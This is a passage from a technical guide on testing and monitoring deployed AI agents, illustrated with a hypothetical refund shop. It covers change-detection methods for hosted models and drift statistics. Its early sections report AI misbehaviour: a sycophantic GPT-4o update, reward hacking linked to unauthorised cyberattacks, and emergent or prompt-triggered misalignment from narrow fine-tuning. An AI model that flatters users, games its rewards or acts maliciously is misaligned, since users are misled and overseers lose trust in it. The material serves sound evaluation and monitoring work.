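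Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

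The live comparison was weak evidence because training had already rewarded user approval. A model trained to please users will do well when users choose which model they prefer. Asking more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The refund shop would have the same problem if it judged the agent by customer ratings, because an agent that paid every claim would get excellent ratings.

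Holding back every release that seems slightly off to someone would be impractical, so it is better to turn the doubt into a test. If the shop's staff say that a new version seems too generous, someone can check 100 of its decisions against the refund policy before the release.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with behaviour or personality could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative, and that it would announce even small updates.

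### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

A fault can persist for months if no test measures it. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's release in November 2025.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality tended to favour responses with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets the company checked. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as those without it.

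The habit also spread to conversations without that personality, where creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy responses. OpenAI suspects that it reinforced the habit by reusing the models' own responses as training data. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the model's mentions of goblins.

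Release tests have missed serious misbehaviour. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the incidents. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training tasks are scored. They trained a model that reward hacks, and the version from before it learned to do so never carried out unauthorised attacks.

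### Narrow training with wide effects

Researchers have deliberately produced more extreme cases in which training changed behaviour it did not target. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They call this emergent misalignment.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in models that learned only from a score that rewarded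 wrong answers.

To find out why, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They looked for features that had become more active after the training, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

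They argue that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give bad advice, and these characters also do other bad things. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an otherwise well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

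*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment in its experiments, but the results depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. Response length explained most of the models' apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples. Once the lengths were similar, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The study also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. The effect is therefore real, but the rate measured in one experiment is a poor guide to the rate in another model or data set.

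A model can look normal in standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of misaligned answers to prompts with and without this resemblance.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
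| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the second and third rows, the only resemblance was an instruction to format the answer as Python code; the questions themselves had nothing to do with programming. The last row qualifies the earlier finding that models stay well behaved when users explicitly ask for flawed code. That finding still nearly holds for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time in the same test.

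### How far this applies to ordinary updates

Nearly all of these experiments used deliberately bad data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same data sets do not cause comparable misalignment, so further training alone does not explain it.

A small amount of bad data can also affect a model without changing its results on standard questions. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment became visible once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when misalignment scores were still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with only 5% insecure code when the prompt resembled the training data.

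Naturally occurring mistakes seem less dangerous. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real human data, including vulnerable code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models became incoherent and gave misaligned answers, but among the coherent models, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. They also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, though Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some misalignment could remain hidden.

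Reward hacking is closer to what happens in real development, and its effects are less consistent. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated an Anthropic experiment with open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but only some became broadly misaligned.

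Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary harmless training left a model's refusals intact. The researchers then reworded the harmless requests to include words that make the model more likely to refuse, and kept the original helpful answers. After training on this data, the model also complied with harmful requests. Checking the training answers for harmful content would not have revealed the risk, because the answers were all harmless.

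If the refund shop trained its model on past conversations that contained a few honest mistakes, it would have little reason to expect the agent to turn malicious. A smaller habit that spreads, as the goblins did, seems more likely. An agent trained to be lenient about missing order numbers on gifts might become lenient about other missing evidence. After changing how the agent handles one kind of request, the shop should test similar kinds too. It should also put some unrelated questions into the format of a refund request, since a fault may appear only in that format.

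### Matching tests to causes

More runs of the same tests would have helped with few of these failures, because the causes differ.

| Cause | Example | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test cases | Sessions idle for an hour | Include long and interrupted sessions, and turn each complaint into a test |
| A test configuration unlike the public one | The Codex fault in release versions | Test the exact version that customers get |
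| Effects confined to part of the traffic | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Compare results by server, platform and length of session |
| Interacting changes | The combined GPT-4o update | Test the final combination, then remove one change at a time |
| Metrics that reward the fault | Users' approval of sycophancy | Use a measure that played no part in training |

Testing every combination of five changes in an update takes 32 tests, while testing the complete update and the five versions that each lack one change takes six. Removing one change at a time reveals a change that does harm only when combined with the others. It can miss a fault that two changes each cause by themselves, because removing either one leaves the other in place. If the complete update does worse than the old version and no single removal helps, testers should try removing pairs of changes.

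Checking for partial effects is harder for a customer than for a provider. The shop can compare gift orders with other orders, or long conversations with short ones, but it cannot see which server handled a request. It can record the time of each request and any version information the provider returns, then send these records to the provider when failures cluster.

Users' complaints helped reveal most of these faults, and both companies have made reporting easier. Complaints will rarely reveal the refund agent's overpayments, so the shop also has to check a random sample of its refunds.

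## Detecting unannounced changes in hosted models

The refund shop can compare two versions of a model only if it knows the model has changed. It uses the model by sending text to an internet address, called an endpoint, and reading the replies. If the provider changes something behind that address, the shop's baseline may describe a system that no longer exists. The shop needs to judge from the replies whether the endpoint still behaves as it did when the baseline was measured.

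### What a pinned version promises

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and the company does not update its weights or configuration. Names without a date are easy to misread, though, because `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. The difference arises because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation.

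The model behind an alias can change at any time. Google Cloud offers some aliases that switch automatically to each new stable Gemini model. Some models also change while keeping the same product name. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without renaming it.

Pinning a version fixes only the model, not the software that serves it. Anthropic says its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. The Claude serving faults of 2025 were also in this software, and some had more serious effects.

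For models with downloadable weights, the hosting company also chooses the numerical precision. Many companies save money by quantising the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed optimisations that alter a model's outputs.

Hidden instructions, such as the system prompt, can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok model on X ran with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

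Pinned versions also expire. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

A customer can lose access to a model even if the provider hasn't retired it. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them, but said the models were "not deprecated". A customer that had chosen one as a backup but never used it could no longer switch to it.

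### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, checks whether two samples of text come from the same distribution. The reference sample can come from published weights or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. If the refund shop's model has no published weights, the shop has to save reference answers when it records its baseline.

The test has four steps.

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect roughly ten answers to each from the reference and from the endpoint, with the same settings.
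2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Average this similarity within each sample and between the two samples, then calculate: distance = similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them.
4. Apply a permutation test, and conclude that the distributions differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one.

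Suppose answers from the same sample match at 24% of positions and answers from different samples match at 20%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.08. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be nearly equal and the distance close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a hidden watermark. It detected further training on programming data more than half the time, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It also detected every swap between different model families.

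Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted both full and 16-bit precision as faithful. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints passed. Because the tests compared endpoints with a reference, they don't show how often an endpoint changes over time.

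### Tracking the probabilities of one token

An audit that costs under a dollar is affordable once a month, but hourly checks require 8,760 audits a year. Log-probability tracking costs far less. It works with providers that return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues send only the letter "x" and request one token.

1. Repeat the request and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 candidates that the provider returns.
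2. Average each candidate's log probability over the earlier replies and over the later ones. If a reply omits a candidate, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, then average these differences.
4. Shuffle the replies, as in Model Equality Testing, to see whether chance could explain the result.

Log probabilities need to be averaged over repeated requests because they vary between identical requests even when the model is unchanged. A one-letter prompt is enough because further training or quantisation usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities on almost any prompt.

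In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method gave a larger distance to a changed model than to an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. The method could detect a single step of further training but did less well when the training changed only a small adapter.

They also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, sending each one a request every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the distance was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A distance of 1.0 corresponds to probabilities changing by a typical factor of about 2.7.

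There were 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring (one endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year), or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI had no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint-year. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models.

No provider confirmed any of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues asked about. Two did not reply. Nebius and one other provider declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The figure of 0.86 is therefore a rate of large, unexplained shifts in probability, some of which may not have affected users.

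The main obstacle is limited access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block requests for short outputs, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

### Inputs with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes in a model using only the text of its replies. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

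A model gives each possible token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature therefore magnifies small differences. If two tokens are tied and an update raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and detecting the change would take a huge sample. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough.

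If one token already led by a whole point, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature, because the model would choose that token almost every time both before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this contrast in general, for small changes to the weights. For two tokens, their signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*² / *T*²

where *p* is the probability of one token, *d* is how strongly the update changes the gap between the two scores, and *T* is the temperature. With an exact tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks even faster than *T*², and the ratio falls to zero. The researchers call this sharp divide a phase transition.

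Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to small numerical variations between identical requests.

To find border inputs, the software sends many very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first output token varies. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear within three tries 75% of the time. The software then samples each border input 50 times to record how often each token appears.

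To check for a change later, the method sends five border inputs three times each and compares each token's share of the outputs with its share in the reference. The distance for one input is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the reference is an even split between two tokens, a two-to-one result gives a distance of 0.17, and three identical tokens give 0.5. An average near 0.5 across the five inputs suggests that the tokens are no longer tied.

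Chance can also produce this result. Three draws from an even tie are identical a quarter of the time, so all five inputs would look broken in one check out of 1,024. With hourly checks, that would happen about every six weeks.

In laboratory tests on nine small models, B3IT scored 0.90 on the same measure of discrimination, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The claimed 30-fold saving comes from comparing $67 with $2.20.

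The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints and the full five on 69%. They chose cheap endpoints, so the results may not apply to the most expensive models.

For live monitoring, they checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

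Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so this difference does not show that changes are becoming more frequent.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the provider must allow | Requests an hour in the cost estimate | Yearly cost | Discrimination |
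|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Repeated text answers with fixed settings | 25 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Access to log probabilities | 1 | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | 15 | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first two rows come from one study and the third from another that tested more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in discrimination mean little. The first two costs assume that the customer collects ten hours of replies for each side of a comparison, whereas B3IT completes a check every hour.

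B3IT does not suit some of the newest models. Anthropic tells customers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, which always reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 also always reasons first. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that its reasoning text is empty by default, so a customer cannot see the first token.

OpenRouter silently ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, so a customer could believe they were testing at temperature zero when they were not. If neither log probabilities nor low temperatures are available, the customer has to compare samples of ordinary text.

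All three methods can miss a change that affects only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You? (2026)* describes the replies in such cases as a mixture:

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

Here *P* is the advertised model's distribution of replies, *R* is the substitute's, and ε is the share of requests that reach the substitute. If ε is 0.8%, as it was early in the Claude routing fault, a B3IT check of 15 independent requests has an 11% chance of reaching the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model, instead of testing only whether the average has changed.

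### From an alarm to a regression test

An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters to the shop's customers. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two Llama endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy on programming problems. One alarm in the log-probability study probably came from a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

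The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing Model Equality Testing does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A new safety classifier might block some refund requests but not the test prompt "x". A provider could also recognise the test prompt and treat it differently from other requests.

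The cheap test is still useful for deciding when to run the expensive one. The shop could proceed as follows.

1. Run the cheap check every hour.
2. After an alarm, repeat the check with new requests and look for an announcement from the provider.
3. If the difference persists, run the full regression suite and compare the results with the baseline.
4. If the suite passes, record the date and collect new reference replies for the cheap check. If it fails, send the affected kinds of request to staff and report the evidence to the provider.

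If the model changes 0.86 times a year, real changes would trigger the suite about once a year. Running its 400 requests every hour would take 9,600 conversations a day, about 19 times the shop's normal traffic. The shop should also run the suite on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, to find changes that the smaller check misses.

When the suite passes after an alarm, the shop should keep its original regression results as the baseline. If it replaced them each time, small declines could each pass and add up to a large one.

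Harmless infrastructure changes can set off many alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but a customer whose regression suite still passed would have had nothing to fix.

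Some endpoints vary so much that alarms become useless. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model at DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the same model at Moonshot, its developer, triggered none. The shop should check how much its endpoint varies over a few weeks before relying on the alarm, and may prefer a more stable host.

The threshold must also account for repeated testing. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy of raising an alarm only when a running statistic exceeds a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. A higher limit makes small changes slower to detect. In Leshin and colleagues' own tests, Stability Monitor detected most changes at the next check but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

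A customer who only wants to know whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model can use a test designed to ignore small variations. *KBF* (2026) compares answers to questions at the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

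If the regression suite fails and the provider does not undo the change, the shop needs another model quickly. The shop would therefore benefit from keeping a second pinned version that has already passed the suite, and using it occasionally.

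## Monitoring performance against a baseline

To find out whether its agent still works, the refund shop has to compare the agent's live results with those it recorded at release. Endpoint checks are not enough because they can only detect whether the provider has changed the model, and customers, products and policies change as well.

### What to record at release

A success rate alone is little help in finding the cause of a problem. The baseline should also describe the requests, the agent's actions and what people did afterwards, as in this invented example.

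| Record | Baseline | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input mix | 70% damaged goods, 20% changes of mind, 10% gifts | New kinds of customer, or a bad batch of goods |
| Outcomes | 5% unacceptable in a random sample that staff review | A worse agent, or harder requests |
| Refusals | 12% of requests | A stricter agent, or more late requests |
| Hand-overs | 25% of conversations | A less confident agent, or database faults |
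| Tool use | 2 calls per conversation, 1% of which fail | A changed data format, or an agent that repeats itself |
| Cost | 3 cents per conversation | Longer conversations, or more reasoning |
| Human corrections | Staff reverse 10% of the refusals that customers appeal | Wrong refusals, or more lenient staff |

Each row can have more than one explanation, so the shop has to read the rows together. A rise in refusals from 12% to 18% is not a fault if the share of requests that arrive after 90 days has risen by as much. For hospitals, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends a similar list, including how often staff override the system and which data are missing.

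The shop needs one baseline on its 400 saved requests and another on live traffic. The saved requests never change, so a worse result on them suggests a problem with the agent. Live results also depend on what customers ask. If live results get worse while results on the saved requests stay the same, the cause is probably outside the agent.

### Choosing the reference period and groups

The reference period for live traffic should cover at least a few full weeks of normal business, excluding launch days and outages. A shop with strongly seasonal trade should also keep last January's figures to compare with this January's.

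The period must also be long enough to give a precise failure rate. If staff review 25 random conversations a day, four weeks gives 700 cases, and a measured rate of 5% is accurate to about ±1.6 percentage points. Only 70 of those cases are gift requests, so a 5% failure rate for gifts is accurate to about ±5 points. The shop should choose a few groups that matter and review extra cases from the small ones.

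Some groups can't be monitored separately because the records don't identify them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its makers may validate it at many hospitals, but clinics with poorer cameras may then become its main users. Nobody can monitor that change if the data don't include the camera used or other relevant attributes.

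Some monitoring systems keep updating the baseline, for example by comparing each month with the one before. This can hide a slow decline. Suppose the failure rate of a shop's AI agent starts at 5% and rises by 0.2 points a month. The rate reaches 7.4% after a year, but a monitor set to raise an alarm at a one-point rise over the previous month never does. With the original baseline, the same limit would trigger an alarm in the sixth month. The monthly comparison is still useful for finding sudden faults, so the shop can run both. When the shop changes its refund policy, it needs a new baseline, but it should keep the old one and record why the baseline changed.

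The workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST left open, among other questions, how large a departure from the baseline should trigger action. The shop can at least decide how many extra wrong refunds it would tolerate, then check that its sample is large enough to detect that many.

### Measuring change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a mix of categories has moved:

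PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the shop's mix of requests moves from 70/20/10 to 50/30/20.

| Kind of request | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 70% | 50% | −0.2 × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.067 |
| Changes of mind | 20% | 30% | 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.041 |
| Gifts | 10% | 20% | 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.069 |

The total is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a small change and one above 0.25 indicates a large one, so this change is moderate. The PSI equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old mix to the new one plus the divergence in the other direction.

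The rule of thumb ignores sample size. Even when nothing has changed, the PSI for *k* categories averages about (*k* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With 400 old requests and 100 new ones, that is 0.025 for three categories but 0.24 for twenty, so chance alone would often produce what looks like a large change. An empty category makes the index infinite, which is another reason to merge rare categories.

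The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare quantities such as order values without grouping them into categories. At each price, it compares the shares of old and new orders below that price, then takes the largest gap. If 60% of old orders and 48% of new ones cost less than $50, the gap at that price is 0.12. With 400 old orders and 500 new ones, chance alone would produce a largest gap above 0.09 only about 5% of the time, so 0.12 is good evidence of a change. With 50,000 orders in each sample, even a gap of 0.01 would be statistically significant, though it would hardly matter in practice.

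Neither method works directly on free text or images. Software can first turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how much more alike messages are within each sample than between the two samples. Model Equality Testing applies MMD, with the same reshuffling, to a model's outputs.

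MMD can need a lot of data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially raised the share of men among chest X-ray patients. Their detector detected a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 images, but never found a significant change with samples of 500. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

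### Why changed inputs don't always mean more failures

The effect of the shop's new mix depends on which requests the agent handles badly. These three invented agents all fail on 5% of requests under the old mix.

| Damaged goods | Changes of mind | Gifts | Overall, old mix | Overall, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 8% | 20% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 6% | 3% | 2% | 5.0% | 4.3% |

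The PSI is 0.18 in every row, but one agent gets worse, one stays the same and one improves.

Performance can also fall when the inputs look the same as before, such as when the shop stops refunding sale items. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination and would dangerously overestimate them afterwards.

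Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should be triggered by a rise in errors, not by harmless changes in the data. In one experiment, they gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digit across the image looked like the mildest distortion to a person, but only that distortion consistently pushed the network's error rate past the permitted limit.

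Input measures are still very useful because they don't require known correct answers. The shop can calculate them the same evening and use them to decide which conversations staff should review.

### Detecting a rise in failures

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a method from factory quality control that adds up evidence, case by case, that the failure rate has risen. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers have also applied it to medical AI. A shop could use it to check whether wrongly paid refunds have doubled from 2% of reviewed cases to 4%.

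1. Start a running sum at 0.
2. For each failure, add ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693.
3. For each success, add ln(0.96/0.98), which is −0.0206, so the sum falls by about 0.021.
4. If the sum drops below 0, reset it to 0.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches 4.

Each amount is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at a 4% failure rate than at 2%. One failure outweighs about 34 successes. At the baseline rate there are about 49 successes for each failure, so the sum keeps falling back to 0. After a doubling there are only 24, and the average change per case is

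0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

At that rate the sum takes roughly 500 cases to reach 4, or somewhat fewer in practice because the resets stop it from going negative. If the failure rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs about once every 10,000 cases. Raising the threshold to 5 would make false alarms nearly three times rarer, but detecting a real doubling of the failure rate would take about 125 more cases.

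At 25 reviews a day, reviewing 500 cases takes 20 days. In that time the agent handles 10,000 conversations and makes about 200 more wrong payments than it would have at the old rate. The shop can shorten the delay by reviewing more conversations or by watching for a larger increase. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger increases in errors sooner.

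CUSUM depends heavily on an accurate baseline. If the shop sets its baseline at 2% but the true failure rate was 3% all along, the sum drifts slowly upwards and false alarms are frequent. A baseline of 8 failures in 400 cases, or 2%, is compatible with a true rate from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so the shop needs more than 400 cases before it starts monitoring.

The false-alarm figure also assumes that failures are independent. Six failures in a row set off the alarm, and one wrongly recorded batch of orders could cause all six. Such an error would deserve attention too, but it wouldn't mean that the agent's general failure rate had doubled.

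### Looking repeatedly without raising false alarms

Repeating an ordinary significance test multiplies the false alarms, as with the hourly endpoint checks. Even weekly tests at the usual 5% level have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting all the accumulated data after each new case causes a similar problem. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound set to a 10% error rate, more than 10% of runs soon had a false alarm.

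One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. If each look gets half as much as the one before and the total is 10%, the tenth look has to use a significance level of about 0.01%, which is so strict that the test misses most real changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence bound that is valid at every moment at once.

1. From the cases tested before release, calculate an upper limit on the baseline failure rate.
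2. After each new case with a known result, calculate a lower limit on the average failure rate since release.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the average failure rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the method ever raises an alarm stays below a chosen level, however often the shop checks. The method doesn't assume that the inputs change in any particular way.

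The upper limit on the baseline failure rate depends on the formula used. For the shop's 20 failures in 400 saved requests, a general-purpose formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a limit of 11%, while a method suited to rare failures gives about 7%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the live failure rate would have to be convincingly above 13% using the first method, or 9% using the second.

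An average over the whole period since release also reacts slowly once the agent has a long good record. Suppose it has handled 10,000 reviewed cases with 2% failures when the rate jumps to 4%. The average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 3%, while CUSUM would take about 500 to raise an alarm. To react faster, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the average time between false alarms. CUSUM suits a shop that wants to catch sudden changes and can accept an occasional false alarm, while the original test is better for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as withdrawing a medical device.

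### When right answers come late or never

All these tests count failures, so someone has to know which cases failed. A hospital that predicts deaths within 90 days has to wait three months to check a prediction. The shop may never hear about a wrongly paid refund. Rao and colleagues list a lack of reliable correct answers to check against as one of the main barriers to monitoring.

The most dependable remedy is for staff to review a random sample. Complaints and pop-up surveys can't replace this review because, as one workshop participant told NIST, mostly unhappy people respond. The sample has to match the current mix of requests or be reweighted to do so. Kore and colleagues warn that a hospital whose mix of patients changes can get misleading results if it keeps sampling in the old proportions.

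Routine work sometimes produces labels without extra effort. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, suggests comparing an AI system's output with the radiologist's final report. This comparison is less reliable if the radiologist saw the output before writing the report, because the report may then repeat the system's mistake.

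If a model's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence estimates its success rate without the need for labels. The estimate fails when the error rate changes without a matching change in confidence. For example, after the sale-item policy changed, the refund agent would be wrong more often but just as confident. Most agents are also overconfident to begin with, as Rabanser and colleagues found.

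A more elaborate approach trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tried this on chest X-ray classifiers. Their predictors explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images, but they describe their version as weak and don't treat its results as evidence against the method in general.

**Model judges.** A language model can score every conversation for much less than a person would cost, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the refund agent fails on 5% of requests, and the judge catches 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 3% of the good conversations. It reports a failure rate of

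0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 3% = 6.9%

If an update makes the judge stricter, so that it wrongly flags 6%, the reported rate jumps to 9.7% although the agent hasn't changed. An update that made the judge more lenient could hide a real decline. The shop should pin the judge's version, keep a set of conversations that people have scored, and rerun the judge on them regularly. When it has to replace the judge, it should score the same few weeks of conversations with both judges.

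**Combining people and judges.** Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human labels to correct many model-made ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

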